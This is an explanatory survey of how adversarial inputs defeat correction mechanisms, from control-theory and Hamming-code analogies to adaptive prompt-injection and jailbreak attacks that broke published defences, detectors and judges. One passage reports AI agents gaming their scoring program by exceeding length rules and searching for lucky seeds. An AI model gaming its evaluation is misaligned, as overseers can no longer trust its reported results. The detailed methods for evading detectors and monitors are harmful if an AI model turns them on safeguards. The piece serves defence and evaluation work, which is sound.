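# Whether adversarial inputs can defeat automatic correction in AI systems

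## How automatic correction works and what counts as defeating it

In automatic correction, part of a system, called a corrective mechanism, detects an error or unsafe state and acts to remove it without human help. A thermostat corrects the temperature of a room, and an error-correcting code repairs a message corrupted by noise. Many AI systems also have corrective mechanisms. Some image classifiers clean a suspicious picture before they label it, some language models criticise and rewrite their own drafts, and chatbot companies often run a second model that screens each exchange and can cut it off.

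Most errors that reach such mechanisms are accidental, but someone chooses an adversarial input, often with an automated search, to make the system fail. A mechanism that repairs nearly every accidental error can fail every time against a person who picks the error. The reasons are easiest to see in feedback control and coding theory, two older fields where the arithmetic is short enough to do by hand.

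### The loop and its range

A corrective mechanism has a state, a measurement of how far that state is from its target, a rule that turns the measurement into a correction, and a limit on how much it can correct. In a heated room, the state is the temperature, the thermostat compares its reading with the setting on the dial, the rule turns the heating on when the room is too cold, and the limit is the boiler's maximum output. On a cold enough night with the windows open, the room gets colder even with the boiler at full output. Every part of the mechanism still works, but the room has left the range of correction, which is the set of states or inputs from which the mechanism can bring the system back to acceptable behaviour.

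A small example gives this range an exact size. Take a system whose state is a single number $x$, with zero as the target:

$$x(t+1) = 1.2\,x(t) + u + d$$

Here $u$ is the correction, which must stay between $-1$ and $1$, and $d$ is an external disturbance. The factor 1.2 makes the system unstable because any error grows by 20% at each step if nothing opposes it.

Suppose first that $d$ is zero. When $x$ is large and positive, the best available correction is $u = -1$. The error then shrinks if $1.2x - 1 < x$, which means $x < 5$. The same holds for negative $x$ by symmetry, so the system returns to zero from any $|x|$ below 5. At exactly 5 the error stays constant, and beyond 5 it grows even under full correction.

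Now let an adversary choose $d$, up to 0.5 in size. The adversary pushes away from zero every time, the condition becomes $1.2x - 1 + 0.5 < x$, and the range shrinks to 2.5. (Inside it the system comes back to within 0.5 of zero, because the adversary can still jog it at each step.) For a growth factor $a$, a correction limit $U$ and a disturbance limit $D$, the range is

$$\frac{U - D}{a - 1}$$

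and it vanishes altogether once the adversary can push as hard as the controller.

If the state starts at $x = 3$ with no disturbance, the next state is $3.6 - 1 = 2.6$, and the state then goes through 2.12, 1.54 and 0.85 to zero. With the adversary pushing, the next state is $3.6 - 1 + 0.5 = 3.1$, the one after that is 3.22, and by the ninth step the state has passed 5. The adversary can then stop, because even full correction with no disturbance can no longer bring the system back. If a coin toss set the direction of each push instead, the same nine pushes in a row would have a 1 in 512 chance of occurring, and in nearly every other case the pushes would cancel enough for the state to return.

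Control theorists have studied this set since the 1960s. Stoorvogel, Saberi and Shi (2004), in *Properties of recoverable region and semi-global stabilization in recoverable region*, define it as the set of starting states that some control can drive to zero without breaking the system's constraints along the way. Hu and Lin (2001), in *Null Controllability*, treat the same set for systems that move in steps, like the one above. Because the definition requires only that some control exist, the recoverable region is the largest that any controller could achieve, and a particular controller may recover from fewer states. A system that returns to safety only after passing through a forbidden state has not recovered under this definition.

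A limit on correction is more worrying when errors grow by themselves. Stoorvogel and colleagues cite a 1990 theorem of Sontag and Sussmann by which a bounded correction can bring a linear system back from every state only if no part of that system grows exponentially when left alone. If the 1.2 in the example were 0.9, the range of errors that could be corrected would be unlimited. The damage comes from combining instability with limited correction, which Stein (1989) emphasized in *Respect the Unstable*, a well-known lecture to control engineers. A language model produces each word from the words before it, so a bad opening can affect whatever follows. This is some reason to suspect that its errors grow by themselves, though only measurement can settle whether they do in a given model.

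### Random errors and chosen errors

Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, began working on error correction because of the laboratory's relay computers, which ran unattended through nights and weekends. Two or three relays out of 8,900 failed each day. Self-checking circuits caught these failures but could only stop the calculation. *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes* (Hamming, 1950) described how the machine could also correct the error.

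His seven-bit code carries four bits of information, in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, and three check bits, in positions 1, 2 and 4. Each check bit makes the number of ones even within a group of four positions:

- the first check covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- the second covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- the third covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7

The decoder repeats the three checks on the word it receives. It adds 1 if the first check fails, 2 if the second fails and 4 if the third fails, and the total is the position of the wrong bit. Here is what happens to the codeword for the number 12.

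| What happened on the line | Word received | Checks that fail | Bit the decoder flips | Number it outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0111100 | none | none | 12 |
| Bit 5 flipped | 0111000 | first and third | 5 | 12 |
| Bits 5 and 6 flipped | 0111010 | first and second | 3 | 2 |

In the last row, the decoder followed its rule but flipped a correct bit, turning a word with two errors into one with three. The result is the valid codeword for 2, so every check passes and the output shows no sign of the failure. Any two codewords differ in at least three positions, so after one flip the received word is still nearest to the right codeword, but after two it is nearer to a wrong one.

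If noise flips each bit independently with 1% probability, about 0.2% of seven-bit blocks will have two or more flips, which is too many for the code to correct. Without the code, four bits would arrive damaged 3.9% of the time. An adversary who can flip two bits in each block defeats the code every time, whichever of the 21 possible pairs they choose.

Two flips in seven bits is a much higher error rate than 1%, but an adversary does more damage than chance even with the same total number of flips. A thousand blocks contain 7,000 bits, so a 1% flip rate gives 70 flips. Scattered at random, they ruin about two blocks. An adversary can place them in pairs to ruin 35 blocks, and can choose which 35. A mechanism's success rate under random error therefore depends both on how much error it can absorb and on how rarely chance concentrates errors where it can't correct them, and the second factor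 gives no protection against an adversary.

Adding redundancy raises the number of errors a code can handle, but there is still a limit. Hamming added an eighth bit that checks all the others, which lets the decoder detect a double error, though not repair it. Three flips still look exactly like one, so the decoder miscorrects them. He also pointed out that a designer can trade repair for detection. If a code's words differ in at least five positions, it can repair two errors, repair one and detect up to three, or repair none and detect up to four. The designer of an AI system can similarly choose whether the system should fix a doubtful answer or decline to give it.

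Coding theory has studied both random and adversarial errors from the start. Claude Shannon modelled noise as a random process with known odds, while Hamming allowed any pattern of errors up to a fixed number. *Optimal Rate Code Constructions for Computationally Simple Channels* (Guruswami and Smith, 2010) compares the two models. Against random flips at a rate $p$, the best codes can devote a share $1 - H(p)$ of the transmitted bits to the message, where $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ measures the uncertainty that the noise adds. At one flipped bit in four, this share is about 19%. If an adversary chooses which quarter of the bits to flip, and the receiver must settle on a single answer, the share falls towards zero as messages get longer, even with the best code.

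Results are more hopeful for an intermediate kind of adversary. Guruswami and Smith built codes that achieve Shannon's full rate against an adversary who knows the code and the message but must choose the error pattern without seeing the random choices the sender made while encoding. The advantage disappears if the sender makes no random choices. The damage an adversary can do therefore depends on what they can see as well as how much they can change.

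### Four ways to defeat correction

An attack defeats a correction mechanism when the system does not return to acceptable behaviour. Triggering the mechanism is not enough, and a mechanism can be defeated even when it runs exactly as designed, as Hamming's decoder was. The parts of the correction loop suggest four ways to attack it.

The most direct way to defeat automatic correction is to push the state out of its range. Flipping two bits does this at once, and nine pushes of 0.5 do it gradually.

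An attacker can also corrupt the measurement of the error. The controller in the example acts only on a reading of $x$. If the true state is 3 and a compromised sensor reports $-3$, the controller pushes the wrong way and the state moves to $3.6 + 1 = 4.6$. Another false reading of this kind leads the controller to push the state out of range, to 6.52, without any outside disturbance.

In a quieter version of the attack, the true error starts at 0.1 and the attacker subtracts the exact error from each reading. The reading stays at zero, so the controller does nothing, and the error grows by a fifth at each step, passing 5 after 22 steps. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2012) gives the general form of this attack, in which false data make an unstable part of a system unobservable. It also covers attacks that disturb the physical state while altering the measurements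 to hide the disturbance. An attacker can also use a cruder method, recording the readings from a normal day and playing them back, which *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) includes among stealthy attacks.

An attacker can also leave the measurement alone and keep the error below the detection threshold. Almost every mechanism tolerates small errors, since otherwise noise would constantly trigger it. Suppose the controller acts only when $|x|$ exceeds 1. An attacker can hold the state at 0.9 indefinitely with a steady push of 0.18 towards zero, which stops the error from growing until the controller reacts. The harm stays small here because the controller checks the same quantity that matters. Often the two quantities differ, and an attack that stays under the threshold can then be catastrophic. In *The Vulnerability of Cyber-Physical System under Stealthy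 Attacks*, Sui, Mo and colleagues (2020) call an attack stealthy if it causes only bounded changes in the signal that a detector monitors, and they call a system vulnerable if some stealthy attack can destabilise it. They derive exact conditions for vulnerability, and for systems that are not vulnerable they bound the gap between normal and attacked performance.

An attack that gets past the detector in use is not necessarily undetectable, which is a much stronger property. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* defines an undetectable attack as one that every monitor of a given class misses. According to *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026), an attack that is stealthy against a detector built on a running model of the plant may still show up on a detector of another type. A second detector of a different type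 can therefore be worth adding, though another monitor of the same class would not help against an undetectable attack.

The last way to defeat automatic correction is to keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 63% after a hundred attempts and more than 99% after five hundred. How much protection a mechanism gives by stopping 99 attacks in 100 therefore depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. In practice, the attempts may not be independent. A mechanism may block the same attack in the same way each time, so that repeating it gains nothing, while an attacker who learns from each refusal does better than these figures.

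### Adversarial inputs to AI systems

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, gives the usual definitions of the several kinds of adversarial input that machine learning researchers distinguish.

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has modified so that a trained model misclassifies it or misbehaves. The classic cases are images. Researchers have altered stop signs so that a classifier labels them as speed limit signs, and have caused self-driving cars to swerve into the oncoming lane. In many image attacks, the change is so slight that a person would hardly notice it.

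A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained or configured it to refuse. The attacker is the user, and any harm usually falls on other people.

In prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in a web page, an email or a document. When a language model reads that material during a task, the hidden instructions divert it from what its user wanted. The user is often the victim, as when a model that manages someone's email forwards private messages to a stranger. Vassilev and colleagues call this kind of attack indirect prompt injection, and use "direct" for cases where the user supplies the instructions. They trace the weakness to the fact that language models receive data and instructions through a single channel, with no separate one that only the rightful user can write to. Databases had much the same flaw decades ago, when attackers typed commands into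 forms that expected names.

These attacks use the same four routes as the attacks on the toy system. The first is a push out of range. Safety training covers a narrower set of inputs than the rest of a model's training, so the model may understand a request in a rare language or a simple cipher but never have learned to refuse it. Attackers can also interfere with the measurement whenever a model judges text they wrote, since the text can influence the judgement as well as the answer. Crescendo, an attack that Vassilev and colleagues describe, stays under the threshold by moving towards a forbidden answer over several turns, each of which seems innocent by itself. Repetition is also easy because an attacker can automate it, using one model to write jailbreaks to try on the target and another to score the results.

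The analogy is limited. The toy system's state is a single number, and "acceptable" means close to zero, but nobody has a comparable description of what a language model is doing when it drifts towards a harmful answer. The four routes are still a useful list of what to check in a language model, but the toy system's formulas do not apply to it.

### Where correction sits in AI systems

Designers have placed corrective mechanisms at almost every stage between a request and its consequences.

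- At the input, software changes the material before the main model processes it. It may remove noise from an image or paraphrase a prompt. SmoothLLM, one of the methods that Vassilev and colleagues survey, runs several randomly altered copies of a prompt through the model and combines the answers, which multiplies the cost and can lower the quality.
- In the activations, the numbers that pass between the layers of a network while it works, a mechanism can look for abnormal patterns and shift them back or stop the computation.
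- In the draft, a critic judges a proposed answer and the model revises it. The critic is the model or program whose judgement tells the system whether its draft is acceptable, and it may be the same model under different instructions.
- In the reasoning, a model that works through intermediate steps before it answers has a chance to notice a mistake, or a rule it was about to break, and turn back.
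- In an outer screen, separate classifiers check what the user sends, what the model writes, or both, and end the exchange if they find something harmful. Vassilev and colleagues warn that attackers can target these classifiers too, and that they may fail on the same inputs as the model they guard.
- In later repair, the company that runs the system logs its use, finds an attack that worked, and then bans the account or fixes the weakness. People usually take part in this, so it is only partly automatic, and the loop takes far longer to close than any of the others.

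Vehicles that steer by their sensors are the clearest case to add to this list. They use a feedback loop in the original engineering sense, with a physical state and a physical limit on how sharply the wheels can turn.

One line of algebra gave the range of correction for the toy system, but larger systems are harder, even in control theory. Stoorvogel and colleagues note that the computation needed to find a recoverable region numerically grows exponentially with the number of variables, and their systems have known linear equations. A large neural network has billions of parameters and no such equations, so testers mostly estimate its range by attacking it and recording which attacks succeed. A successful attack can establish that an input lies outside the range, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that no such input exists. Vassilev and colleagues caution that evaluations may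 miss weaknesses that someone with more time, more resources or better luck would find.

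## Setting up the test: the attacker's access, attempts and method

A failed attack tells a tester little unless the attacker had a fair chance of success. The tester therefore has to describe the attacker as precisely as the system. Security researchers call this description a threat model, and for a corrective mechanism it has to settle five things:

- which failure counts as a success for the attacker
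- what the attacker can see and what they can change
- how much computation they can spend
- how many attempts they get
- what they find out from each attempt

Suppose a company claims that its email assistant "corrects for" prompt injection. That claim is too vague for any experiment to refute. The company could make it testable by claiming that the assistant will forward a password in fewer than 1% of conversations when the attacker can send the user one email, has tried 10,000 drafts on the same model beforehand and doesn't know what is in the mailbox. Changing any of those conditions produces a different claim, which may be false even if this one is true.

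*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) sets out a threat model for Google's Gemini models. The attacker writes a text, such as an email or a calendar entry, that Gemini will retrieve while working for a user. They can't change the user's request, and they don't know the private data in the conversation, such as a passport number or a password reset code. The attack succeeds if Gemini calls a function that sends the data to the attacker, and a program can check this without interpreting Gemini's answer. The same text is tested on 500 conversations that the attacker hasn't seen, and the attack success rate is the share where the data leaks. Against a version of Gemini 2.0 without defences, a highly successful text cost less than $10 to produce.

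Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish three levels of access. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would alter the output. One kind of black-box access gives the attacker the model's replies and the probabilities behind them, and the other gives only the replies. Nasr and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a convention that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 work on military ciphers. They assume plenty of computing power too. In their view, a defence that a cluster of GPUs can break in a day lacks the kind of security a good cipher has.

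The feedback an attacker gets matters as much as its access. A thief may have to try all 1,000 combinations of a three-digit lock that only opens or stays shut, but needs at most 30 tries if the lock clicks at each correct digit. Shi and colleagues faced an all-or-nothing result, because Gemini either made the harmful function call or didn't. They created partial feedback by counting how many character edits separated Gemini's reply from the call they wanted. A reply that called the right function but left out the passport number then scored as a near miss, and the attack could build on it.

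### An attack built for the defence

A static attack stays the same whatever the defence, while an adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the particular defence under test. The choice between them can reverse a test's result, as it did for Gemini 2.5.

Shi and colleagues had fine-tuned this model on successful injections, each paired with a safe response. They first tested it on 1,799 prompts containing injections that their automated attacks had produced against Gemini 2.0. The success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5. They then reran the attacks with Gemini 2.5 as the target. One of these was a tree search, in which a language model writes candidate texts, tests them and discards the weak ones. This search succeeded in 94.6% of conversations in a scenario where the leak went through the user's calendar.

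The results also depended on the choice of adaptive attack. Another method adds random tokens (words or fragments of words) to the injected text and keeps those that raise the chance of success. In the calendar scenario, it worked in 98.6% of conversations against Gemini 2.0 but in none against Gemini 2.5, so a team using only this method would have reported perfect protection there.

Adaptive attacks aren't always stronger than static ones, which are prepared against the undefended model. Shi and colleagues ran three attacks against each of eight defences added to Gemini 2.0. The adaptive version matched or beat the static one in 16 of the 24 pairings, and the static version did better in the other eight. They suspect that some defences make the feedback guiding the attack's search noisy without removing the weakness, similar to gradient masking in image classifiers. A tester should therefore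 run both kinds and report the highest success rate.

To defeat a self-correcting system, an attacker must make the model err in a way that the corrector misses. Suppose that on ordinary inputs the model errs 5% of the time and the corrector misses a tenth of those errors. The system then fails on 0.5% of inputs, and the attacker has to find one of them. An attack tuned only to make the model err will mostly produce errors that the corrector catches, so the tester would overestimate how well the corrector withstands an attacker who also tries to get past it.

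Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, wrote both conditions into the attack. They tested eight defences on agents built from two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B, using 100 cases in which injected text tries to trigger a harmful action or steal data. To beat a detector, their search looked for a string of tokens that minimised

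$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{detect}}$$

The first term is small when the agent is likely to use the attacker's tool, and the second is small when the detector is likely to classify the text as harmless. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. One detector had caught 61% of the plain injections. After the joint search, it caught 1% of injections on one agent and 10% on the other.

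Attacking a paraphraser needed a different approach, because rewording destroys an optimised string. Zhan and colleagues first found a string that worked on the agent, then a second string that led the paraphraser to reproduce the first. On the Llama agent, strings made without regard to the paraphraser succeeded in 8% of cases, and the adapted strings succeeded in 54%.

The attack's final success rate was above 50% against every defence, including adversarial fine-tuning, which had cut the success rate of plain injections on the Vicuna agent from 56% to 12%. The models were small and old, the attacker had white-box access, and Zhan and colleagues tested each defence alone. Combining several detectors might have made the joint search harder.

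### The attack loop and its four versions

Most adaptive attacks on language models repeat four steps, according to Nasr and colleagues. The attacker proposes candidate inputs, scores the system's response to each, selects the most promising inputs, and updates the method for producing the next batch. The four versions they used differ mainly in who or what proposes the inputs.

Gradient attacks need white-box access. The best-known, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses gradients to estimate which token replacements would make a chosen reply more likely. It tries a batch of these, keeps the best and repeats. It usually runs for 500 steps with 512 queries each, a total of 256,000 queries for a 20-token string. Nasr and colleagues consider such attacks unreliable on language models because text is discrete. A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and replacing one token with another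 is a larger change.

In the reinforcement-learning version, the attacker is a language model that sends a candidate input, sees the response and a score, and tries again for up to five rounds. Nasr and colleagues ran 32 such sessions for each case, then adjusted the attacking model's weights to favour what had scored well. Against one defence, the attacker failed at first, then found a few inputs that partly worked and quickly refined them until they fully broke the defence.

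The search version doesn't change the weights. A language model receives a selection of past attempts with their results and writes new variants, which a second model scores from 1 to 10. A database keeps strong candidates of different kinds so that the search doesn't narrow to one idea too early. Each search could make up to 800 queries.

Nasr and colleagues ran the human version of the attack as an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote an injection, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and revised their text.

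Any automated attack loop optimises a score that is only a proxy for real success. In one experiment, the attacker could choose both the word it had to make the model print and the text around it. It soon learned to repeat a string many times, because language models tend to continue a repetition. This raised the score without showing that the defence had failed. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

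### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues used these methods against 12 published defences, in a paper released in October 2025 and later presented at the USENIX Security 2026 conference. Most of the defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

| Defence | How it works | Best automated result |
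|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text with special delimiters | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by optimisation | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against injections | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against injections | 96% |
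| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a secret test task | bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 95% |

The percentages are shares of test cases. They can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's own test procedure where they could and chose the attack that looked most likely to work against it.

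Static tests can make defences such as Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching look much stronger than they are. The fixed injections supplied with AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office and travel tasks, had succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time. Successful attacks on Prompt Sandwiching often presented the malicious action as a necessary step towards what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request, as Prompt Sandwiching does, doesn't stop such an attack, because the model already treats the malicious action as part of that request.

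Of the 12 defences, MELON is the closest to a self-check. It runs the agent once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if both runs take the same action, since that action must have come from the untrusted text. When the attacker didn't know about this method, a search for injections reached a 76% success rate. When the attacker had a full description of the defence, the search found injections that had different effects in the two runs, and the success rate rose to 95%. Keeping the method secret gave some protection, but much less than MELON's original evaluation suggested.

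The underlying model also mattered. With GPT-5 Mini in place of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search succeeded in 47% to 81% of cases, depending on which of the seven defences was used, compared with 75% with no defence. The lowest rate was against Spotlighting, so that defence may have helped this model somewhat. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test this.

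Human attackers did better than the search, partly because many people worked on each combination of task, model and defence, while the search ran once. On each of the 29 combinations that both attempted, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best of them broke 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

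The competition also shows why a success rate needs a clear denominator. MELON cut the share of successful submissions against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%. That greatly reduces the chance that a single attempt succeeds, but 250 submissions at the lower rate would still produce one success on average.

Nasr and colleagues left out defences that settle an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because most of their test attacks can't work against such a design. But an agent built this way can't do tasks in which the plan has to depend on what it reads.

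### What later attempts add

The competition allowed people to learn from their failures. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the ICML machine learning conference, measured how much such learning helps an attacker. It has 21 scenarios in which an AI agent has a task and a rule to follow, such as reviewing a vendor without raising its score based only on the vendor's own claims. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each took turns as attacker and defender. The attacker could try up to 15 times and see all of the defender's earlier replies, but the defender could not see earlier attempts.

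On the first round alone, attackers won between 0% and 1% of contests, depending on the defending model. By the fifteenth they had won 7.9% against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini. Over all 945 contests, the share broken rose like this:

| Rounds allowed | Contests the attacker won |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.7% |
| 5 | 5.1% |
| 10 | 9.0% |
| 15 | 11.4% |

The curve was still rising at round 15, where Jain and colleagues stopped to limit the cost.

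Some of this rise might come from luck, since 15 attempts offer more chances to win than one. To separate luck from learning, Jain and colleagues gave two groups of attackers the same number of attempts (15) on three scenarios. Those who could see their past attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, and those who couldn't won none.

Memory also helps the defender. When the defending model could see the earlier attempts, the attack success rate on selected scenarios fell from 31 of 54 to 17 of 54. A threat model should therefore state whether an attacker can open a fresh session after each refusal. A company that links a user's sessions may be safer than it appears in the standard test, unless the user opens a second account.

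Jain and colleagues also saved 62 successful sequences and replayed them. These worked again in 67% of trials against the same model, but in only 12% against the other two. Even a new collection of successful attacks is therefore a poor test of a model that was not used to create it.

The overall averages don't show how much the models differ in what they get wrong. In a scenario about protecting a previous user's password, Opus failed 9 of 15 contests and the other two models failed one each. In another, where the attacker forged reviewers' scores for a conference paper, Gemini failed 8 of 15 and the others failed none. Larger follow-up tests confirmed both patterns. Adding one paragraph of advice about which parts of an input to trust reduced successful forgeries from 13 in 45 to none, but password leaks stayed at 18 in 45.

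### Attack algorithms written by AI agents

Tailoring an attack used to take weeks of expert work, which gave designers of defences a practical excuse not to do it. *Claudini* (2026) shows that AI agents can now do much of that work. The agents had a library of more than 30 published gradient attacks, a fixed computing budget and a program that scored new methods. They read the earlier results, wrote a new algorithm and tested it, repeating this cycle about 100 times in a run.

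One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that screens messages for other models. The attack succeeds if the model labels a harmful request as safe. The test set was 40 requests that the agents hadn't used during development, all about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The best existing algorithm succeeded on 19 of them and the best new one on 32.

In a second experiment, the agents developed algorithms for making three unrelated models print random tokens. The best one then succeeded in all 50 test cases against the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The best conventionally tuned algorithm succeeded in 82%. The agents' algorithm carried over to the new model, but it still had to search for a new string in each case. The injection only had to make the model print a fixed word, which is easier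 than making an agent leak a password.

The agents mostly recombined known ideas and tuned their settings, and they did much worse without the library. They also gamed the score. In one run, after ordinary improvements had stopped, the agent made its strings longer than the rules allowed and searched for lucky random seeds, which improved the results on its practice case but not on the held-out ones. All the new algorithms need white-box access, so they directly threaten models with public weights but are much less of a threat to a system that shows only its replies. *Claudini* proposes that every new defence should have to survive this kind of automated attack. That seems a reasonable minimum for defences with public weights, now that such attacks take little human labour.

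### The arithmetic of attempts

The 63% chance of a break after a hundred independent attempts at 1% each comes from a general formula. With a probability $p$ per attempt, the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

At the 0.4% that MELON allowed in the competition, this gives 33% after 100 attempts and 98% after 1,000.

The same formula limits what a tester can conclude when no attack succeeds. Suppose a tester draws 300 attacks at random from a collection and all of them fail. If the true success rate were 1%, the probability of this result would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%, so the tester can be roughly 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. But a rate just under 1% would still give an attacker with 300 attempts about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with the same confidence that 1,000 attempts have at most a 5% chance of producing a success,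 the tester would need about 58,000 trials with no successful attack.

An upper bound on attackers' success rate applies only to attacks drawn from the same collection and in the same way as those tested. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, attackers without memory won 0 of 36 contests, which puts their true success rate below about 10% with 95% confidence. Attackers with memory won 36% of the same contests, so the bound for attackers without memory did not apply to them.

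Independence is a strong assumption too. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) studied a very simple attack that makes small random changes to a forbidden request and submits the variants until one works. The share of requests broken after $N$ attempts, written ASR, roughly followed the curve

$$-\log(\text{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model. This let testers forecast the result of a large attack from a tenth of the samples. It also means that success grows far more slowly than the formula for independent attempts predicts.

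Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, explain the slower growth by differences between requests. Some give way almost at once, others almost never, and the stubborn ones dominate what remains after many attempts. They describe the spread of success probabilities with a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For large $N$, the share of requests still unbroken is then approximately

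$$\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. The smaller $\alpha$ is, the more requests are nearly immune. With $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 4$, values that Feng and colleagues use in a simulation, the average chance per attempt is 9.1%. The table compares this mixture with a set of requests that all have exactly that chance.

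| Attempts per request | Broken if all requests are alike | Broken if requests vary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 61% | 41% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 74% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 89% |

In the right-hand column, each tenfold increase in attempts eventually leaves about 40% of the previously unbroken requests unbroken. Feng and colleagues used results from 100 attempts per request to predict the result at 1,000, with an average error below 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simple baseline. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random text changes did worse than a more sophisticated attack on a single attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth.

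A later paper, *Escaping Alignment* (2026), disputes that the data follow a clean power law and attributes an apparent speed-up at very large $N$ to the limited size of the datasets. A forecast over one tenfold step, like the one Feng and colleagues tested, is safer than a forecast over three such steps. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends checking how many distinct replies the attempts produced, because identical attempts that get identical replies add nothing.

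The measure of success also has to match the threat. *The Great Pretender* (2026) contrasts requests on which an attack succeeds at least once with requests on which it succeeds every time. If an attack works on half of its attempts, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds and a 0.1% chance that all ten do. The first measure matters to an attacker who needs a dangerous answer once and can recognise it, while the second matters more if the attacker has only one attempt and must rely on the result.

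### How a weak defence can look strong

A static test can make a défence that does nothing look effective. Nasr and colleagues found that GPT-5 Mini, with no added defence, resisted all of AgentDojo's fixed injections, but the adaptive search beat it in 75% of cases. If a filter that let everything through had been placed in front of that model, the attack success rate on the fixed set would still have been zero.

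Allowing too few queries has a similar effect. When MELON protected GPT-5 Mini, successful searches needed a median of 110 queries, so a test that stopped at 100 would have missed at least half of the breaks. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with Spotlighting, the median was 14. Because no fixed number of queries suits every system, it is more informative to publish the full curve of success against number of attempts, as Jain and colleagues did.

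Using a language model to judge whether an attack succeeded introduces a less visible error. It is easy to check whether an agent has sent an email, but deciding whether a long answer gives real help with a forbidden request takes judgement, and testers usually leave that to another language model. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared such judges with human votes on 596 answers. Three general-purpose models identified between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers. If an attack succeeded on 40% of requests, the worst of these three would detect success on about 2% of requests and the best on 26%. Adding harmless-sounding text around a harmful answer, without changing the answer itself, reversed the judges' verdicts between 57% and 100% of the time. A defence might therefore appear to make a model safer when it only makes the model more apologetic.

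Judges also mark harmless answers as harmful. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), human reviewers agreed with an automatic judge on only 1,437 of the 6,642 answers it had marked as harmful. Repeated sampling makes such false alarms more damaging. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, an attack that makes 1,000 attempts on a request has a 63% chance of being counted as successful even if the model never gives any help. The study found that Best-of-N attacks benefited especially from these false alarms.

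The two kinds of error don't cancel out, and they can reverse a comparison between models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes a jailbreak that, according to a rule-based judge, succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT judge, the figures were 64% and 36%. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) proposes replacing the judge's single open question with several simpler tasks. The method is designed to avoid counting false successes, even if it misses some real ones, which suits a researcher who wants to show that an attack works. Someone certifying a defence needs to avoid missing real successes, and should have people check a sample of the answers that the judge labelled safe.

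Finally, a tester has to measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, on the same system and with the same settings as the attack. Stronger correction usually increases over-refusal, and a system that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. With the Protect AI detector, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, down from 74%, and adaptive attacks still succeeded 90% of the time. Zhan and colleagues didn't measure the effect on normal use, so their results don't show which of the eight defences would be worth having.

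A defence's effect on legitimate requests is sometimes harder to see in a test. The most effective defence that Shi and colleagues combined with Gemini 2.5 was a warning, placed after the untrusted text, not to reveal private information. It reduced the tree search's success rate in the calendar scenario from 94.6% to 6.2%. The same warning could also stop the assistant from sending a passport number to a travel agent when the user wants it to, and a test without such requests would not detect this.

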